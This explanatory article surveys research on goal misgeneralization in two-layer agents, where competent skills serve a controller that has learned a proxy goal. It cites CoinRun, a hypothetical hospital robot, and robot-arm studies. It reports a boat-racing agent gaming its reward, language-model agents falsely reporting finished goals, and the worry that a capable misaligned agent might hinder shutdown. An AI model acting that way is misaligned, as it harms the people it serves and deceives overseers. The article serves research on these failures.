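# Goal misgeneralization in hierarchical agents, where competent skills serve a controller with the wrong goal

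## Two-layer agents and the difference between failing and pursuing the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a machine-learning system, in circumstances unlike those of its training, still acts competently but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Hierarchical agents split their decisions between a controller, which chooses what to do next, and a library of skills, which carry out the choice. If the controller has learned the wrong goal, the agent will do the wrong thing even when every skill works as it should. This differs from the more familiar failure in which the skills themselves stop working, and much of the subject depends on distinguishing the two.

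Most of the research comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its rule for acting is its policy, written π(a | s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward the agent can expect over time. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, write this total as R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on, where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

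Reward shapes a policy during training, and the finished policy usually runs without it. Training preserves whatever behaviour earned reward in the situations that came up. Those situations and their frequencies make up the training distribution. A distribution shift is a difference between this distribution and the one the agent meets in use.

### The CoinRun experiment

In the standard example, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates each level. The agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It earns points only by touching the coin, which is worth 10. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin lay at the right-hand end next to a wall, and the agent learned to get there reliably. The researchers then put the coin in random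 places the agent could reach. The agent generally ran past the coin, still coping with the obstacles, and continued to the end of the level.

The intended goal was to reach the coin, but the agent behaved as though it had learned a proxy goal, "move right", which led to the same behaviour as long as the coin was at the end of the level. To test whether the proxy was instead "go to the wall", the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, so "move right" fits its behaviour better. The coin still had some influence on the agent, which missed fewer coins than a policy that couldn't see them would have. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

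Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which, after a distribution shift, an agent gets low reward but still acts capably and appears to be optimizing a reward other than the one it trained on. In a capability failure, the agent no longer does anything effective. For example, a CoinRun agent might die on the first obstacle, or get stuck and reach neither the coin nor the end of the level.

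Their formal version compares two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. One treats the agent as pursuing some reward R from a list of candidates, and averages over the list:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

Here η(R) is the weight given to each candidate before seeing the path. The other explanation, p_dev(τ), treats the agent as a "device", a fixed table from observations to actions with no goal behind it. Goal misgeneralization means that reward is low but p_agt(τ) is on average greater than p_dev(τ). The rule worked on a small grid with scripted paths. It assigned a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position, and about 0.07 to paths that wandered at random unless they struck a memorized route. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and *A Definition of Catastrophic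 Performance* (2026) points out that they never formally define low reward.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) add a condition that matters for layered agents: in the new setting, the agent must still have the capabilities that the intended goal requires. If it lacks them, they count the case as a capability failure, whatever the agent seems to be aiming at. They show both kinds of failure in one simulated world, where an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order and had learned to follow an expert partner who knew it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and collected so many penalties that it would have scored higher by standing still, even though it could observe its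 own past rewards.

"Goal" in these definitions describes behaviour and implies nothing about what the agent represents internally. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, give some evidence that the word is more than a convenience. They trained 108 agents to find a particular coloured shape in a maze, most of them on two such targets in succession, and then offered each agent pairs of objects to choose between, a choice that training had never rewarded. A single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores. The mazes were small, but an agent acting erratically outside its training would not be this predictable.

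### When a proxy can survive training

A distinguishing situation is one in which the intended goal and the proxy goal call for different choices. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) define this precisely in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, using the example of a mouse in a maze whose cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the corner. A maze is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short on the intended goal by more than a set amount, C.

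A shift is dangerous when distinguishing situations make up a small share α of training and a larger share β of use. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also allow for training that finds only a policy within some tolerance ε of the best. They prove, for rewards scaled between 0 and 1, that if α is no greater than ε, then some policy within that tolerance pursues the proxy perfectly in use and falls more than βC short of the best result on the intended goal.

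The theorem shows that such a policy can pass training. How often training produces one depends on what the learning method learns easily. In CoinRun, α was initially zero, and raising it to 2% made a large difference.

### When the reward itself is wrong

Goal misgeneralization is easy to confuse with a wrongly specified reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the usual example of a wrongly specified reward, an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire and crashed into other boats, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

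That agent did what its reward encouraged, whereas the CoinRun agent had a correct reward and scored poorly on it once the coin had moved. Langosco and colleagues use the score on the training reward as a practical test, with a high score indicating a wrong reward and a low score indicating a misgeneralized goal. Shah and colleagues distinguish the cases by the feedback, which is incorrect when the reward is wrong but only underspecified when a goal misgeneralizes, because more than one goal fits it.

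*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both faults can occur in the same system. Sometimes nobody can tell which one caused a behavior. InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned "give an informative answer" from harmless questions and applied it to harmful ones. But the raters had instructions to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have rewarded such answers. Shah and colleagues list the case only as a possible example of goal misgeneralization.

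### Controllers and skills

The CoinRun agent is a single network that turns pixels into moves. A two-layer agent has two policies. The controller, π_H(z | s), looks at the state s and picks a subgoal z. A skill, π_L(a | s, z), then picks the actions, given the state and the subgoal. At the moment the controller decides, the agent's overall policy is

π(a | s) = Σ_z π_H(z | s) π_L(a | s, z)

with an integral in place of the sum if subgoals vary continuously. The subgoal then stays fixed for k steps, and the controller chooses again. Any instruction the agent has received counts here as part of s. Wibault, Gorceix and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, give a maze example in which z is "a point two metres down" and a is a set of torques on the robot's joints. In the words of *τ0-VLA* (2026), which describes a robot system of this type, the upper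 policy determines which subtask is "currently appropriate" and the lower one how to execute it. The channel through which z passes is the interface.

One widely used form of skill is the option, which has a condition for starting, a policy and a condition for stopping. In Klissarov and colleagues' example of grasping, the option can start when an object is near the robot and stops when the robot is holding it, so k varies from one use to the next. A fixed k is the special case in which the option stops after a set time.

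Goal-conditioned skills replace the list of separate options with one policy that takes a target as input. In *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*, Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017) built a system in which the upper layer outputs a target state for the layer below, which has a limited number of attempts to reach it before it gets a new target. Their simulated ant robot uses three such layers to cross rooms, and the lowest layer drives the joints.

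In many current robots, the controller is a language model and z is a phrase. SayCan, an early example, used a language model to plan over the robot's existing skills, taking into account which of them the robot could carry out. Hi Robot, which *Physical AI* (2026) surveys along with several successors, uses a model that reads images and text to break a task into steps and passes each step to a learned low-level policy. Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, show that such systems fit the options scheme, with the phrase as the option and a rule for handing control back as its stopping condition. Among the rules they compared, a detector that judged whether the robot had finished the step did consistently well. For a plain timer, they recommend 4 to 8 seconds. z can also be a two-dimensional path, a picture of the desired result or a mid-level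 motion command (*Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2026).

The two layers need not be two separate networks. The robot model π0.5 is a single model that first predicts a subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then the movements for it. Klissarov and colleagues argue that hierarchy lies in how an agent learns its behaviour, whatever its architecture, so a single network may contain options that nobody can locate. CoinRun is good evidence that a capable agent can pursue a proxy goal, but it provides no evidence about which layer of a two-layer agent would hold that goal, because the CoinRun agent has no separate controller and no z to inspect.

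### A hospital robot

Suppose a hospital robot delivers medicines using skills for navigating, opening doors, grasping and placing. Its designers trained it in wards where the nurses' station was always at the end of the corridor, and they rewarded it only when medicines arrived at the station. The reward was correct, but the controller learned to deliver to the end of the corridor, which was the same place in those wards. The robot then moves to a new ward, where the station is halfway along the corridor and a public waiting room is at the end.

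An agent that sets its own targets can choose the wrong target or fail to reach the one it chose. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) maps the distinction of Langosco and colleagues onto such agents in this way. For the robot, this gives four combinations, since the target can be right or wrong and the robot can reach it or not.

| | Skills work in the new ward | Skills fail in the new ward |
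|---|---|---|
| **Controller has the intended goal** | The robot stops halfway and places the medicines on the station's counter. | The controller asks for the station, but the gripper slips on an unfamiliar door handle. The robot waits at the door with the medicines on board. |
| **Controller has the proxy goal** | The robot opens the door, steers round the trolleys, passes the station and leaves the medicines on a table in the waiting room. | The controller asks for the end of the corridor, and the gripper slips on the same handle. The robot waits at the door with the medicines on board. |

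The delivery to the waiting room is goal misgeneralization in the full sense. It meets the condition Shah and colleagues add, because a robot that can reach the waiting room and put down a tray there could have done the same at the station. This combination of competent skills and a wrong goal deserves serious attention because the skills get practice on every errand in every ward, while the controller was trained with the station in only one place.

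The two robots stuck at the door look the same to an observer in the corridor. One needs only a better door skill, while the other also needs a different controller, because fixing its door skill alone would let it continue to the waiting room, which is the wrong destination. An investigator can tell them apart by inspecting their subgoals or by replacing one layer with a version known to be correct.

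The table also simplifies by assuming that the controller has some goal, right or wrong. A controller in an unfamiliar ward might instead lose its way and send the robot back and forth between the lift and the linen cupboard. That would be a capability failure in the upper layer, even though every skill works. The table's columns and rows are not independent either. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) cautions that in real settings a wrong goal may often lead to a capability failure. If the waiting room has a thick carpet and the robot has only ever driven on hard floors, the proxy goal will take it to the one place in the building where its wheels stick. The maintenance log will then record a wheel problem, even though the wrong goal sent the robot there.

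## The argument that good skills make a wrong goal worse

The delivery to the waiting room combined a wrong choice of destination with good execution. An argument with four premises concludes that two-layer agents are prone to this combination:

1. The skills learn to reach many different subgoals, because they have plentiful data.
2. The controller learns from far fewer decisions. An episode of 1,000 steps with a new subgoal every 50 steps gives it only 20 choices.
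3. In training, a proxy goal selects nearly the same subgoals as the intended goal.
4. A distribution shift can break that match while leaving each skill in familiar conditions.

After such a shift, the agent competently pursues the proxy goal.

### What each premise requires

Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization in any agent. Training must be varied enough to produce robust capabilities, and a proxy must correlate with the intended goal during training but diverge from it later. Under the four premises, the robust capabilities are in the skills and the proxy is in the controller.

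Premise 1 has to hold for wrong destinations as well as right ones. Skills can acquire this breadth easily, because a failed attempt at one subgoal is often a successful example of another. A robot that sets out for one doorway and ends up at the next has still practised reaching a doorway. But if a skill works best on the subgoals that served the intended goal in training, it may fail on the way to the waiting room, which would be a capability failure. Experiments that give the same skills both wanted and unwanted subgoals test this premise.

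Premise 2 is harder to support. Over 100,000 episodes of the kind described, the skills take 100 million actions and the controller still makes 2 million choices. The number of those choices that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy matters more. If one episode in 1,000 contains a single such choice and the rest contain none, the controller gets 100 informative choices out of 2 million. Having fewer choices can even help, because the credit for a reward at the end of an episode is divided among fewer of them. The premise also fits poorly when the controller is a language model, which has learned from a great deal of text before its first task. A direct test would vary the number of controller choices while holding the share of distinguishing situations fixed.

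For premise 3 to hold, a proxy must exist and training must settle on it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a lemma about two goals that have exactly the same best policies throughout training but diverge badly somewhere outside it. If training can return any robustly capable agent that performs best on the intended goal during training, it can return one that pursues the other goal. Like the theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the lemma establishes only that such an agent is possible.

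Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour a proxy that is simpler than the intended goal or that gives more frequent feedback. In one of their mazes, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was a good policy. When the researchers tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. A controller that sees only a simplified description of the world may have even less information to tell two goals apart. Researchers can test this by changing what the controller observes.

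Premise 4 requires a shift that changes where things are without changing how they work. For example, the station might move while the door handles and floors stay the same. Researchers can check this after the shift by replacing the controller with one known to be correct. If the agent succeeds, the skills still work in the new conditions.

Even when all four premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow with certainty. Langosco and colleagues describe their conditions as "by no means sufficient". Brown and Young treat the outcome as something to predict, and they placed each of their maze agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments to test whether knowing how an agent was trained could predict the goal it would pursue.

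### Multiplying wrong choices by skill reliability

Suppose the robot now works in a set of new wards, and in 80% of its deliveries the station is somewhere other than the end of the corridor. A controller with the proxy goal chooses the wrong destination in all of those, so the chance of a wrong choice, q, is 0.8. Each delivery takes five skill calls, for example to open a door or put down the tray. If each call works with probability r, independently of the others, and one failure ends the trip, then

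P(completed wrong delivery) = q × r⁵

P(completed correct delivery) = (1 − q) × r⁵

and the chance of a failed trip is 1 − r⁵. An engineering team then improves the skills so that r rises from 0.90 to 0.99.

| Outcome | r = 0.90 | r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed wrong delivery | 47% | 76% |
| Completed correct delivery | 12% | 19% |
| Failed trip | 41% | 5% |

The better skills multiply both wrong and correct deliveries by about 1.6, so there are still four wrong deliveries for every correct one. In the original wards, where the two goals coincide, the same upgrade raises correct deliveries from 59% to 95%, and designers who test only there will see an improvement with no downside.

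Better skills also let the robot complete longer errands, including wrong ones that were once too long for it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same assumption of independent steps to calculate how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to s. With reliability p per step, that length is ln s / ln p. For an even chance of success, the length is between 6 and 7 calls at a reliability of 0.90 and about 69 at 0.99.

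These numbers depend considerably on the assumption that errors are independent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* also shows that language models don't stay equally accurate throughout a long task and that they may correct their mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls independent errors "a useful null model" and describes outcomes that tend to be either fine or catastrophically bad. If the robot's failures clustered completely, so that on a given trip either every call worked or none did, the upgrade would still increase wrong deliveries, but by much less, from 72% to 79%.

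### When the net effect is harmful

More wrong deliveries come with more correct ones and fewer failed trips, so the net effect depends on what each outcome costs. Let B be the benefit of a correct delivery, W the cost of a wrong one and F the cost of a failed trip. Turning one failed trip into a completed one saves F and brings on average (1 − q)B − qW. Better skills therefore do net harm when

qW > (1 − q)B + F

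Suppose a correct delivery saves the staff 10 minutes and a failed trip wastes 2. With q at 0.8, better skills do harm if a wrong delivery wastes more than 5 minutes. If a porter can bring the tray back in 3 minutes, the upgrade cuts the average loss per trip from about 1.1 minutes to 0.5. If staff need 20 minutes to find the tray and replace the medicines, the loss grows from about 9 minutes to 13. In both cases the hospital would lose less time by switching the robot off, but somebody has to notice the problem first.

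If the controller is usually right, with q at 0.01, better skills do net harm only when a wrong delivery is worse than losing 1,190 minutes (nearly 20 hours) of staff time. That is implausible for a tray of sandwiches but easy to imagine for opioids left where a child can reach them.

### Agents that plan with a model of the world

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, make a similar point about model-based agents, which plan by predicting the results of their actions. Such an agent can have a transition model, p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), which predicts the next state, and a reward model, p(r_t | s_t), which predicts the reward in that state. PlaNet, their example, generates many action sequences, predicts where each would lead, and estimates its total reward. A more accurate transition model would probably make the agent more competent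 in new situations. But if the reward model is systematically biased, the same improvement could increase goal misgeneralization, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

The transition model roughly corresponds to the skills, and the reward model to the controller's goal. The analogy is incomplete because better skills left q unchanged in the hospital calculation, whereas a better transition model can change the planner's destination as well as its chance of getting there. The planner searches for the plan its reward model scores highest, and more accurate predictions can lead it to one it would otherwise have missed.

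Two-layer agents can also behave this way if the controller considers what its skills can do, as SayCan does. Suppose the robot can't open the waiting-room door, so its controller chooses the station instead. A better door skill would then raise q itself, and the four-to-one ratio in the table would no longer be reliable.

### Whether competence is worse than confusion

Mikulik (2019) argued in *2-D Robustness* that capabilities and alignment are separate axes of robustness, and that more robust capabilities are good only if alignment becomes more robust too. For some systems, people might prefer an agent that is totally confused in a new situation to one that competently pursues the wrong objective, since a sufficiently capable agent might hinder attempts to shut it down. Mikulik acknowledged that the two axes had no obvious measure. Researchers can partly solve this problem in a two-layer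 agent by estimating q from the subgoals that pass through the interface and r by testing the skills on their own.

Langosco and colleagues likewise suggest that goal misgeneralization might be more dangerous, because a capable agent can use its abilities to reach "arbitrarily bad states". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that more capable AI systems could pursue misaligned goals more effectively. In the hospital calculation, this danger corresponds to how large W can become.

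For their claim about arbitrarily bad states, Langosco and colleagues cite *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), which studies a proxy that leaves out some of the things people value. The agent moves resources from the omitted things to those the proxy counts. If this process converges, it drives the omitted things to their minimum, but it may not converge, and convergence alone doesn't guarantee a bad result. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that, however small the error allowed in a proxy, some proxy within that limit is catastrophic. It also says that the example in its proof is not particularly natural, and predicts that the most natural proxies will be well aligned if the conditions on them are strong.

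Both results concern how bad the outcome can be when an agent strongly optimizes a faulty proxy, and neither estimates how often training produces a catastrophic proxy. CoinRun's "move right" is a mild proxy because the agent can do little worse than miss a coin. The argument that skill makes a wrong goal more dangerous is strongest when the proxy rewards getting ever more of something, such as money or control, and the agent's skills are general enough to keep getting it.

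### Dangerous incompetence

Incompetent agents can also do serious harm. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes language-model agents that could carry out complex tasks but frequently reported achieving goals they hadn't. They also made commitments they couldn't enforce. One agent declared more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but answered the next person who addressed it.

A robot that gets stuck at the door and records the medicines as delivered is worse than one that only gets stuck, because the nurses won't know to send a replacement. This raises F in the inequality. If a failed trip wastes 30 minutes instead of 2, better skills do net harm only when a wrong delivery wastes more than 40 minutes. The objection therefore refutes any general rule that a competent agent with a wrong goal is worse than an incompetent one, but not the narrower claim about cases where the wrong result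 does far more harm than a failure.

### Recovery from errors

Skilled agents may also notice and correct errors, but whether this helps depends on the kind of error. Giving the robot a second, independent attempt whenever a skill fails raises reliability from 0.90 to 1 − 0.1², or 0.99. This is the improvement in the table, and it raises completed wrong deliveries from 47% to 76%. The controller would have to recognize a wrong destination as wrong to recover from it, but reaching the waiting room is a success under the proxy goal.

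Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, provide indirect evidence from 95 failed runs of six multi-agent language-model systems. In 68 of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only 7. The systems responded in some way in 34 runs, usually with a retry or a new plan. Four responses removed part of the faulty information or belief, and none removed all of it. A new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief behind the error. The researchers judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated the error.

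These figures can't show how often recovery succeeds, because the study covered only failed runs. A language model made the judgements, and nobody reran the agents to check them. Most of the errors were wrong decisions or invented facts, with no sign of a proxy goal. The study does support the claim that recovery can fail when it doesn't change the plan, even if the agent can see the necessary evidence.

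An agent could also check its subgoals before acting on them. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* describes agents with an estimator that can reject bad targets, and argues that this reduces goal misgeneralization. Such a check should work well against targets the agent can't reach, but the waiting room is easy to reach, so the estimator would need another criterion to reject it.

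### Mistakes with no goal behind them

The argument assumes that the controller's wrong choices follow a proxy goal, but they might be inconsistent instead. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found evidence of inconsistent errors in language models. They generally ran each task at least 30 times and divided the error into bias, which recurs from one attempt to the next, and variance, which doesn't. On science questions and software repairs, variance made up a larger share of the error when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

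*Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the share of a model's error due to variance reveals little about whether the model pursues a harmful goal. A model with very little error can count as highly incoherent if most of that error is variance, and a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. In a reply, the research team agreed that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

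Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* that a model's answers can also vary because the question is ambiguous or the model has no preference. They wrote 175 questions meant to exclude both explanations and asked each model every question 20 times. Leading models averaged 1.06 incompatible positions per question, where 1 would mean full consistency. The researchers don't take this as proof that the models are coherent, since their test was designed to catch only glaring contradictions. Models trained on narrow sets of bad examples did contradict themselves, and one gave five incompatible accounts of its own identity.

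None of these experiments isolated a controller directing separate skills. Hägele and colleagues believe the objectives in their tasks were close to what the designers wanted, and they worry that bias would come to dominate where the objective is wrong. Their results show a serious possibility that controllers will make scattered mistakes on long tasks, but they don't show how common proxy goals are.

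The multiplication also applies to scattered mistakes, since a reliable skill completes a random wrong delivery as readily as a systematic one. But scattered mistakes rarely repeat. Suppose a controller with no particular goal picks the station 20% of the time and each of eight wrong rooms 10% of the time. It has a one in a thousand chance of sending three deliveries in a row to the waiting room, whereas the controller with the proxy goal does so every time in a ward with the station halfway along the corridor. Sampling the scattered controller's choice many times and taking the most common answer would usually send the medicines to the station, but doing the same with the proxy controller would still send them to the waiting room.

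## Whether skills are neutral about goals

The calculation for the hospital robot used one reliability, r, for every skill call, whether the controller had chosen the right destination or the wrong one. Using a single r is valid only if the skills are neutral, meaning that each skill carries out any subgoal in its range equally well and has no bias toward particular outcomes. If a skill is biased, the agent can do the wrong thing even when its controller has the intended goal, and premise 1 fails.

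### A test for neutrality

To test a skill, researchers hold the scene fixed, change only the subgoal and record the outcome. Let M(z′ | s, z) be the probability that a skill starting in state s with subgoal z ends up achieving z′. The skill is neutral over a range of subgoals Z if M(z | s, z) is high and about equal for every z in Z and every starting state s it should handle. Designers have to fix Z before the test, for example as one subgoal for each object within the robot's reach, because any skill would pass if they could drop the subgoals that went badly.

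A skill has a capability failure if its errors are scattered or it achieves nothing, but it has a default goal if most of its errors end in the same outcome whatever the subgoal was.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) give a small example from a real robot arm in *When Vision Overrides Language*. They placed three identical white cups in a row and trained the robot model π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle cup and one demonstration for each of the other two. They then gave the model each instruction ten times.

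| Instruction | Went for the middle cup | Went for the left cup | Went for the right cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle cup | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Left cup | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Right cup | 7 | 0 | 3 |

A skill that was neutral about goals would have a ten in every diagonal cell. The robot wrongly went for the middle cup in 15 trials and successfully picked it up in all of them. A test that used only the first instruction would have recorded nine successes in ten trials and would not have revealed the problem.

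### How failed attempts can teach a skill every subgoal

Hindsight relabelling, which Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, is one way to train skills towards neutrality. Suppose a robot is learning to reach doorways:

1. The training program picks doorway A as the subgoal.
2. The robot sets off and ends up at doorway B.
3. The program stores every step of the trip with A as the subgoal. The reward is −1 at each step because the robot never reached A.
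4. The program stores the same steps again with B as the subgoal and recalculates the rewards. The last step now counts as a success.
5. The learning algorithm updates the skill on both copies.

Storing the trip under a second subgoal is legitimate because the subgoal affects which actions the robot takes but not how the world responds to them. The method needs a way to check whether any given state satisfies any given goal, and a way to find a goal that a given state satisfies. It also needs a learning algorithm that can use off-policy data, meaning actions that the skill might not have chosen for the new subgoal.

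Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate the benefit of relabelling with a row of bits, where each action flips one bit and the agent has to match a random pattern. The reward is −1 until the whole pattern matches. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, so an agent acting at random will practically never see a success. A standard algorithm solved the task only up to 13 bits, but with relabelling it solved the task with 50.

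Relabelling encourages neutrality because the stored data pair similar starting states with many different subgoals and the actions that achieved each one. The state alone cannot predict the right action, so the skill has to use the subgoal. But relabelling can create successes only from outcomes that the robot reached. If every trip ends at doorway B, every relabelled success is an example of reaching B.

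Some later methods drop the reward and imitate the relabelled trips. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) points out that these methods teach the agent what its actions achieved but not that they failed to achieve the original goal. A robot that habitually drifts to B when its subgoal is A would get no direct correction. The original method avoids this by keeping the first copy of each trip, with its penalties.

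*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and Saenko, 2018) applied the idea to both layers of an agent. After each move, the skill learns what that move would have been worth for every possible target. The controller learns once per subgoal, from a record in which the state the skill reached replaces the subgoal the controller requested. This lets the controller learn while the skill is still unreliable. In the paper's worked example, an agent must walk along five squares using subgoals at most two moves away. Under favourable assumptions, it learns the best policy for both layers within two episodes, whereas an agent with one layer needs four.

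### Skills and goal choice inside one network

A network trained as a single piece can also contain skills that a separate controller can direct. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained sequence models to predict the next action of agents that visited coloured locations in a particular order. Some agents moved on a grid, and others were simulated four-legged robots. The data didn't include the agents' destinations, but in the grid world the researchers could read them from the model's activations, the numbers passing between its layers.

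They then froze the model and inserted a simple adjustment near its middle layer:

e ← e + Ue

Here e is the vector of activations and U is a matrix, with a separate matrix trained for each subgoal, such as going to the blue location. Switching on a matrix made the model produce actions that led to its subgoal. When the matrices were switched on in the right order, the model had a high success rate on tasks whose subgoals came in new orders and in longer sequences than any in training.

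In the next stage, a second network called a metacontroller learned to produce the matrices and decide when to change them. It generates each matrix from a code z, which it updates by the rule

z_t = β_t z̃_t + (1 − β_t) z_{t−1}

where z̃_t is a newly proposed code and β_t is a switch between 0 and 1. A value near 0 keeps the current subgoal, and a value near 1 replaces it. Without any subgoal labels, the metacontroller learned to switch at the moments when the demonstrating agent changed its destination. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to choose the codes, with a single reward for completing a whole sequence, and reached a high success rate. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same model failed, because random variation in single actions produced a complete sequence only about once in a million attempts.

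Here the frozen model acts as the skills and the metacontroller as the controller. Freezing the model was essential, because when the two were trained together, the metacontroller usually switched once at the start and never again, and later reinforcement learning almost always failed.

The experiment supports neutrality, since the model visited the colours in new orders, which a model with a strong default for one colour couldn't do. But the demonstrating agents had pursued many combinations of subgoals in many layouts, so no layout was paired with just one destination. Kobayashi and colleagues also warn that their setup was controlled. Robots often learn from much narrower data.

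### New instructions in familiar scenes

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Many researchers test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. The standard test differs from training only in small changes to the objects' starting positions.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, made larger changes. Models that had scored over 90% nearly always failed when objects were moved or the task changed slightly, though π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time in one group of tasks with moved objects. Given "xxx" as the instruction, a model made nearly the same movements as before. When the researchers removed the bottle, the model still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. They concluded that the models had memorized their training. But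 moving an object changes the scene as well as the required action, so a failure might only mean that the skill can't cope with the new position.

Fang and colleagues' LIBERO-CF is closer to a neutrality test. Each of its 50 tasks gives a new, feasible instruction in a LIBERO layout where the model had practised a different task. Some instructions name an object that was previously in the background, some require several steps, and some name objects absent from the model's final training. The researchers ran each task 50 times and counted how often a model completed the instructed task and how often it completed the old one.

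| Model | Completed the instructed task | Completed the old training task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 13.8% | 39.3% |

On average, every model completed the old task much more often than the instructed one. The one exception was X-VLA on the tasks with several steps, where it completed the instructed task in 47.6% of trials and the old one in 9.1%.

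The scene itself seems to trigger the old behaviour. Without an instruction, π0.5 still completed 51.7% of the standard LIBERO tasks, compared with 96.9% when it had one. In the group where all ten tasks share one scene and differ only in their instructions, its success rate without an instruction was 10.2%.

Another experiment helps separate a default goal from a lack of ability. Fang and colleagues took the 15 tasks that target background objects and removed the old target from each scene. With the same instructions, π0.5's success rate rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. The model had therefore been capable of many of the tasks it failed, which Shah and colleagues require for a failure to count as goal misgeneralization. The remaining failures may well be capability failures.

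### When the network encodes the request but doesn't act on it

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, removed more of the alternative explanations. In each of ten LIBERO scenes, they changed only the object's name in the instruction "pick up the … and place it in the basket", and kept the robot and the objects the same. All the objects were visible, within reach and had appeared in training. The motion and the destination also stayed the same, so the new request required little that the model hadn't practised.

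The tests covered two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict how a scene will change. Depending on the model, the robot went for the old target in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and the requested one in 0.5% to 13.0%. On a real robot, π0.5 picked up the old target in 74.2% of trials and the requested one in 5.8%, while GR00T N1.7 did so in 90.8% and 3.3%, respectively.

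The researchers then checked whether the name of the requested object was lost inside the network. They ran π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on each combination of scene and instruction and averaged the activations over the words of the instruction. They fitted a linear probe on part of this data. The probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible object and predicts the object with the highest sum. It identified the requested object almost perfectly on the rest of the data.

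This shows that the network hadn't discarded the request, but little more, because the instruction itself contains the object's name. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a successful probe doesn't show that the policy uses the information. They also estimated that the instruction accounted for about a quarter of the inputs' total contribution to the actions for π0.5 in LIBERO and 9.7% on the real robot. Images or the robot's own state accounted for most of the rest. The instruction still had some influence, since replacing it with a random sentence cut π0.5's success on the original object tasks from 98.2% to 64.9%.

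In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) replaced the internal state that guides π0.5's actions during one task with the state from another task. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 trials, compared with none of 200 without the replacement, but it never completed the other task. The state also contained visual information, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction, but it shows that changing the state at this point in the network can change the arm's target.

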